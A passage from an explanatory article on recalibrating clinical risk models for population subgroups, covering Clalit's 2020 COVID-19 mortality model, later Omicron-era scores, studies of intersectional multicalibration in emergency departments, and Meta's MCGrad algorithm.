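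The CDC criteria were also meant to identify people at risk of severe illness. When Barda and colleagues counted severe illness as well as death, the model's AUROC fell to 0.901, and the 5% cut-off caught 73% of cases. About 15 patients per 1,000 became severely ill or died without being flagged, a more relevant figure for planning hospital care than the four missed deaths.

### What ranking and recalibration each contributed

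The AUROC of 0.820 is for predicting respiratory infection or sepsis in the general population, and the AUROC of 0.943 is for predicting death among people who already had COVID-19. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that recalibration raised the AUROC.

If Clalit's correction shifts everyone in a group equally, as the 2017 algorithm does, the baseline model alone determines the order of patients within a group such as men in their seventies. Suppose two women of 82 have baseline predictions of 2% and 12%, and the correction adds ten percentage points to each. The second woman still ranks higher, at 22% to the first woman's 12%, but the ratio of their predicted risks falls from six to less than two. The Chinese data did not show whether the gap between them should stay at ten points or grow as the average risk rose.

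Both the baseline model and the correction can affect how patients in different age groups rank against each other. The baseline model already used age, and the correction raised older people's predictions further. Age accounts for so much of the final AUROC that the correction may have contributed a lot to it, or very little if the baseline model already ranked most old people above most young ones. The article does not report the uncorrected model's AUROC on the same 4,179 patients, which would show how much the correction contributed.

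The correction improved calibration. Barda and colleagues also found that the corrected model had a higher net benefit than the uncorrected one at the cut-offs relevant to defining high-risk groups. But the uncorrected model was a weak baseline, because its developers had trained it to predict a different event. Multiplying every prediction by a single number, chosen to match the overall COVID-19 death rate, would also have helped. Without a comparison with that simpler adjustment, one can't tell how much of the improvement came from correcting each group separately.

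### How Clalit used the predictions

Clalit began using the model widely around mid-March 2020, just before Israel's first COVID-19 death. It defined two risk groups. The very high-risk group had a predicted risk of death of at least 10% if infected and included about 4.3% of members over the age of ten. The high-risk group had a predicted risk of 5–10% and included another 6.7%.

Clalit first used the model for prevention. Both risk groups received text messages explaining their risk, the importance of social distancing and how to get medical care remotely. Members of the very high-risk group also got a phone call from their own care providers. At Clalit's size, that meant calling well over 100,000 people, so a shorter list was attractive.

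Clalit also used the predictions, along with symptoms and possible exposure, to decide who should be tested first. When a patient tested positive, the doctor first judged from the patient's condition whether they needed hospital care. If they didn't, the doctor checked their risk group and reconsidered admission if the risk was very high. High-risk patients could stay at home or elsewhere outside hospital, but with more frequent daily follow-up. The predictions could therefore lead to more cautious care, but they were not a reason to send home a patient the doctor wanted to admit.

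The study measured how well the model predicted deaths, but not whether any of these actions prevented them. The sharp cut-offs would have allowed a fairly good test of the phone calls, because members with predicted risks of 9.9% and 10.1% were practically alike but only the second group was due a call. Any difference in their later infections or deaths would probably have been an effect of the calls.

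Treatment may have distorted the results, as statins may have in the heart disease data. If closer follow-up or hospital admission saved some very high-risk patients, the validation counted them as wrongly flagged.

Barda and colleagues say the most important limitation was that nobody could test the predictions before Clalit used them. They could have chosen the wrong related illness, and a poor model could have misdirected care at a critical time. As a partial safeguard, they had the model and its predictions reviewed manually, using clinical knowledge, before deployment. Such a review would probably catch a predicted risk of 20% for a healthy teenager, but it could hardly have revealed that the death rate among infected patients over 80 would be 31% when the imported rate was about 15%.

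### Vaccines and new variants

The 2020 model had no information on vaccination or previous infection. Barda and colleagues expected that others could easily recalibrate it as death rates for more groups became available. Two years later, Clalit researchers built new models instead. In *Points-Based Models for Predicting Severe Disease related to Covid-19* (2022), Ben Shlomo, Waxman and colleagues confirm that Clalit had used the 2020 model, but they do not say when it stopped or describe an updated version. They cite a simpler points score from May 2020 for the outreach to high-risk members, so it is unclear how long Clalit relied on the March model for the phone calls.

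By then, Clalit had to decide each day which newly infected patients should get COVID-19 drugs, which were in limited supply. Ben Shlomo and colleagues judged the existing tools either too opaque for such a sensitive decision or too crude to offer enough cut-offs. They fitted a logistic regression to 613,513 adults infected during the Omicron wave, between December 2021 and March 2022, and converted it into points that a doctor can add up by hand. Only 0.29% of these patients became severely ill or died. The AUROC was 0.95, and the 5% of patients with the highest scores included 68% of the severe cases.

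Judging by the points, the 2020 model would have become much less accurate once people were vaccinated. A patient in their sixties gets 45 points for age, and one aged 80 or over gets 57, but a vaccine dose within the previous six months subtracts 14. A recently vaccinated 80-year-old therefore scores lower than an unvaccinated 65-year-old with the same illnesses, whereas the 2020 model would almost certainly have rated the older patient at higher risk. Recalibrating by age and sex could not have fixed this. Adding vaccinated and unvaccinated people as groups might have fixed it at least partly, but would have required death rates for each group.

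The absolute risks had changed too. In the Omicron wave, flagging the 5% of patients at highest risk meant using a cut-off of about 1% predicted risk. With the 5% risk cut-off from 2020, the new model would have flagged only about 1% of patients and missed nearly two-thirds of the severe cases.

Ben Shlomo and colleagues left sex out of the new models "due to fairness considerations", although the 2020 team had used it as one of two calibration variables. In their data, 0.38% of infected men became severely ill or died, compared with 0.22% of women. Unless other features account for that gap, the new scores are less accurate for each sex, so Clalit's researchers evidently adopted a different idea of fairness for allocating drugs.

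Israel's second-largest health provider, Maccabi, also built its own model for the Omicron wave. Mizrahi Reuveni, Kertes and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Stratification Model for Severe COVID-19 Disease*, point out that the 2020 model predates vaccines and was built when variants were more virulent. Their replacement includes the timing of vaccine doses and earlier infections, and Maccabi recalculated its members' scores every two weeks. It flagged 75% of the patients who were hospitalized or died, but only 2.7% of the patients it flagged had either outcome, largely because severe illness had become rare.

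## Later tests on changed populations, hospital records and internet systems

Vaccines changed the risk of severe COVID-19 so much that Clalit built new models. Most medical scores are affected by slower changes, such as populations aging, people migrating, or a hospital adopting a score from elsewhere. Kapash and colleagues tested whether group corrections calculated in one population still work in another.

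### Corrections in a changed population

The researchers trained prediction models on real-world medical data and corrected the average predictions for intersections of attributes such as age, gender and socioeconomic status. They then tested the models on populations that differed from the original ones, simulating a change of both place and time in one experiment and a change caused by migration in the other. Across the two experiments, the corrections reduced the mean calibration-in-the-large (CITL) error by an average of 71.8% and its variance by an average of 70.7%.

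If predictions for a typical group were 30% off in the new population, an improvement of that size would leave them about 8.5% off. The fall in variance equals a 46% fall in the standard deviation, compared with 89% and 76% for the heart disease and fracture scores. The comparison is rough because the models and data were different, but corrections would probably lose some of their effect in a new population. An average of two experiments could also hide a much weaker result in one of them.

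Theorists had already suggested that correcting a model's predictions for separate groups should keep them accurate after some changes in the population. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for everybody in a town where half the people have a 5% risk and half have a 15% risk. In a second town, 80% of people belong to the low-risk group, so the observed risk is 7% and the model's prediction is three percentage points too high. A corrected model that predicts 5% and 15% for the two groups would average 7% in the second town, without any new data.

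This works only if the risk within each group stays the same. If better treatment lowers the second group's risk from 15% to 10%, the corrected model's prediction for that group is five percentage points too high, while the uncorrected model's is correct. The results suggest that risks within groups were fairly stable in both experiments, but new treatments or a new disease could easily change them.

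### Finding the cause of an error

Swaminathan, Srivastava and Vickers (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, argue that researchers should find out why a model is miscalibrated before they recalibrate it. Their examples include the heart disease score that Clalit corrected, which overestimated risk in a more recent US study, possibly because the participants ate different amounts of salt and trans fats than people in the decades-old development data. In another example, a prostate cancer calculator underestimated risk, possibly because doctors had started taking 12 biopsy samples instead of six.

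If better diets have lowered the risk of heart disease, recalibration is the right response. The prostate example is harder because twelve biopsy samples can reveal tumours that six would have missed. A recalibrated model would therefore give patients a higher risk even if the disease had not become more common. Before deciding to have a biopsy, a patient would also want to know how many of the additional tumours are dangerous.

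*Against reflexive recalibration* also lists differences in data collection as a cause, which could matter a lot for migrants. Suppose a fifth of newly arrived patients have heart disease that their new clinic has no record of. Their risk is 25% and the other new arrivals' risk is 5%, but the model predicts 5% for all of them. The observed average is 9%, so correcting the group's average adds four points to every prediction. With a treatment threshold of 7.5%, every new arrival would then get a statin, although four in five have a risk below the threshold. Asking patients about their medical history would fix the predictions for those with and without heart disease.

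*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) raises a related problem, that differences in accuracy between groups are hard to interpret without stating assumptions about their causes. But nobody could investigate hundreds of intersecting groups one by one, and patients need predictions in the meantime. A sensible compromise would be to correct the predictions for all the groups and investigate the largest errors first.

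### Single attributes and intersections in emergency departments

Correcting predictions for intersections of attributes requires more data than correcting them for single attributes. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Elle Lett and colleagues measured how much correcting for intersections adds. Their models predicted which emergency patients doctors would admit, so that a hospital could start looking for beds early. They used data from two Boston hospitals, covering 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2011 and 2019 and 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital in the summer of 2019.

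The researchers used multicalibration proper, with an error limit of 0.01 (one percentage point) and a minimum size of 0.001 of the sample. They repeated the experiment 100 times, each time randomly splitting the visits equally between training and testing. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between predicted and observed admission rates across intersections of race, ethnicity and gender.

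| Hospital | No correction | Single attributes | Intersections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel Deaconess | 8.3 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Boston Children's | 11.1 | 8.6 | 8.0 |

Correcting predictions for intersections of attributes reduced the error by 22.3% at Beth Israel and 28.3% at the children's hospital, with almost no change in AUROC. Using intersections rather than single attributes accounted for half of the improvement at Beth Israel and about a fifth at the children's hospital.

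The remaining errors are still far above the one-point limit. Chance explains some of the error in small groups, but not the 8.9-point error among Black women, who made thousands of visits. One possible reason is that the algorithm calculated its corrections from the model's own training data. A model usually fits that data better than new data, so the algorithm would have found too little to correct.

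The evidence for the smallest groups is weak. American Indian and Alaska Native men made up 0.1% of visits to Beth Israel, or roughly 80 visits in each test half. The error for this group fell from 11.9 points with single-attribute correction to 9.7 with intersections. But if 80 visits are spread over ten intervals of predicted risk, even a perfectly calibrated model can show an average gap of about ten points by chance. The researchers report a p-value below 0.001, but it comes from repeatedly dividing the same visits, so it is little evidence that the improvement would hold for other patients.

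The minimum group size was also very low. A share of 0.001 is about 80 visits in a Beth Israel training half and 11 at the children's hospital. With 11 visits and a true admission rate of 16%, the observed rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so adjusting predictions to within one point would mostly fit noise. The JAMIA study's minimum of 5,000 patients was much safer.

A fixed percentage-point limit on calibration error is loose for groups in which the outcome is rare, as with Clalit's COVID-19 model. La Cava and colleagues (2023) point out this weakness in *Fair admission risk prediction with proportional multicalibration* and propose a proportional limit.

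In the emergency study, the researchers also reported fewer missed admissions, which they achieved with a training method separate from multicalibration. The method is meant to reduce the highest miss rate in any group while keeping overall accuracy high. At Beth Israel, it lowered the average share of admissions missed across groups from 14.2% to 13.2% with single attributes and to 12.5% with intersections. At the children's hospital, the intersectional version lowered it from 10.8% to 10.2%.

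For very small groups, these figures are as uncertain as the calibration results. The researchers report a significant improvement for American Indian and Alaska Native boys at the children's hospital. But that hospital admitted American Indian and Alaska Native children on only 11 visits, so a typical test half had five or six admissions for boys and girls combined. Missing one more boy could change the group's rate by 20 percentage points or more.

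Biased records are a concern here too, since the outcome being predicted is the doctors' decision to admit. At Beth Israel, 14% of Black patients' visits ended in admission, compared with 39% of white patients'. Differences in age and illness may account for much of that gap, but a calibrated model would reproduce any part of it that came from unequal treatment.

### When ordinary calibration is enough

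A hospital could skip group corrections if a good model were already accurate within each group. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), Hansen, Devic and colleagues looked at how often this happens. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups, and compared the worst group's error with and without correction.

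On the five tabular datasets, such as survey answers and loan records, models that were well calibrated overall were usually well calibrated within groups too. For simple neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, correction reduced the worst group's error by at most about one percentage point on three of the datasets, but by three to seven points on a dataset of mortgage applications.

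Less well-calibrated models, such as single decision trees, gained five points or more. But isotonic regression, a standard method that doesn't use groups and has no settings to tune, often did nearly as well. It replaces each prediction with the observed rate among people with similar predictions, while keeping everyone in the same order.

Correction can also make predictions worse, as it did on a US survey of medical care with about 11,000 people. After correction with the best-performing version of the 2017 algorithm, a random forest's worst-group error rose from 8.3 to 10.4 points and its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.5%. About 17% of people in the survey had the outcome, so predicting "no" for everybody would be right about 83% of the time. The corrected results were identical for all six types of model, presumably because the selected settings used all the training data for correction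 and left none for training the model.

This is an extreme case of a general trade-off. A model that fits its training data closely makes few visible errors there, so the algorithm needs records held back from training, which leaves fewer to train the model. On the mortgage data, lowering the worst group's error reduced accuracy by about 2%. The trade-off was clearest when the researchers held back 40–80% of the training data, more than most developers would.

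Multicalibration was more useful for large image and language models, where the 2017 algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six tests. For one model used to detect cancer in lymph node images, the error fell from about seven points to two.

These findings do not contradict the JAMIA results, because Clalit was correcting imported scores that lacked some of the attributes defining the groups. Large errors within groups remained after Clalit adjusted the scores to the whole population, so ordinary calibration was not enough. Because the scores already existed, setting aside data to correct them did not weaken them.

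Clalit could instead have trained a new model on its own million patients, with socioeconomic status and immigration history among the inputs. According to Hansen and colleagues, such a model might have needed little or no correction. But correcting an existing score lets doctors keep using one that they already know and that guidelines refer to.

### MCGrad at Meta

*MCGrad*, by Tax, Haimovich and colleagues at Meta (2025), describes an algorithm that searches for groups itself, so engineers need to list only attributes, such as age and country.

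The algorithm uses gradient boosting, the technique behind Clalit's baseline COVID-19 model. In each round, it builds decision trees from the attributes and the current prediction, and uses them to correct that prediction. A tree might correct predictions between 5% and 10% that are too low for older women in one country, which is the kind of error multicalibration forbids. The next round starts with the corrected predictions. The algorithm stops when another round no longer improves predictions on data set aside for checking.

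It was not obvious that these rounds would settle down, because each correction changes the predictions that define the next round's groups. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, proved that they do under certain conditions. The proof resembles the squared-error argument for the 2017 algorithm:

1. Each round removes the errors in the groups defined by the previous predictions. The multicalibration error that remains is at most a constant times the distance the predictions move in that round.
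2. Each move lowers the training loss by at least a constant times the square of its distance. The loss cannot fall below zero, so over T rounds the squared distances add up to at most some constant C.
3. The smallest squared distance is therefore at most C/T, and the smallest distance at most √(C/T).

The bound on the error in the best round shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The proof assumes that each round finds nearly the best possible correction and, for yes-or-no outcomes, that predictions stay away from 0% and 100%.

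This result applies to the training data, and too many rounds can make predictions worse for new people. In tests on five public datasets, error on new data was lowest within two rounds for datasets with 2,000 records or fewer, and after about six rounds for those with more than 20,000. Further rounds raised the error by up to a third on the smaller datasets. Haimovich and colleagues also prove a bound for new data, but it does not cover ordinary decision trees, and halving it requires roughly 64 times as many records. A small hospital would have to use held-out patients to decide when to stop adding rounds.

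Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with other methods on 11 public datasets. Across a very large collection of automatically generated groups, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by 56.1% on average, compared with 9.6% for isotonic regression and 1.4% for the 2017 algorithm. On short lists of groups chosen in advance, the gap was smaller, with reductions of 54% for MCGrad and 36% for the 2017 algorithm. On the medical survey that Hansen and colleagues also used, MCGrad reduced error across the large collection by only 2.8%.

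The results for isotonic regression seem to conflict with those of Hansen and colleagues, but the two teams measured different things. Hansen and colleagues measured the size of the error. The Meta team used a measure from *Measuring multi-calibration* (Ido Guy and colleagues, 2025), which divides each group's error by the amount expected from chance. An error of the same size therefore counts for more in a larger dataset, and the largest here had 3.2 million records. Ido Guy and colleagues themselves found isotonic regression to be a strong baseline.

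Meta uses MCGrad in hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions a second. In one test on live traffic, the team compared MCGrad with Platt scaling, an ordinary calibration method, for 27 models already in use. MCGrad did significantly better for 24 of them and replaced the older version. On another platform, the team compared 120 models with and without MCGrad. Overall calibration error improved for 86% of them, with a median reduction of 54%. Log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily, improved for 88.7%, but the median reduction was only 1.4%.

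In a second round of production tests on 65 models, calibration error rose by at least 26% for the worst-affected tenth of models. These results do not support the claim in *Beyond average*, a London School of Economics article by Barlow and Titherington (2026), that MCGrad "guarantees it will not harm the base model". Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse and mostly found mistakes by engineers, such as using training and test data from clearly different populations. They also warn that MCGrad may reduce accuracy when the population changes after training. Hospitals would face both engineering mistakes and population changes.

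Clalit's researchers corrected predictions for groups defined by attributes such as ethnicity and immigration history because they wanted the scores to be fair to those groups. Many of Meta's engineers had no particular groups in mind and corrected predictions to improve them overall. Speed also matters far more to Meta. With 1,000 groups, the 2017 algorithm took about five milliseconds per prediction, which is too slow for many websites, but at that rate a health system could score a million patients in under an hour and a half.

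Meta has stronger evidence than Clalit about performance in live use, because its team compared two versions of the same model on current traffic. But these results measure accuracy over all users, so they don't show whether predictions improved for specific groups. The JAMIA study measured improvement within groups, but only on past records. A health system could combine the two approaches by randomly assigning clinics to the original or the corrected heart disease score, then comparing statin prescriptions and heart attacks within each patient group.
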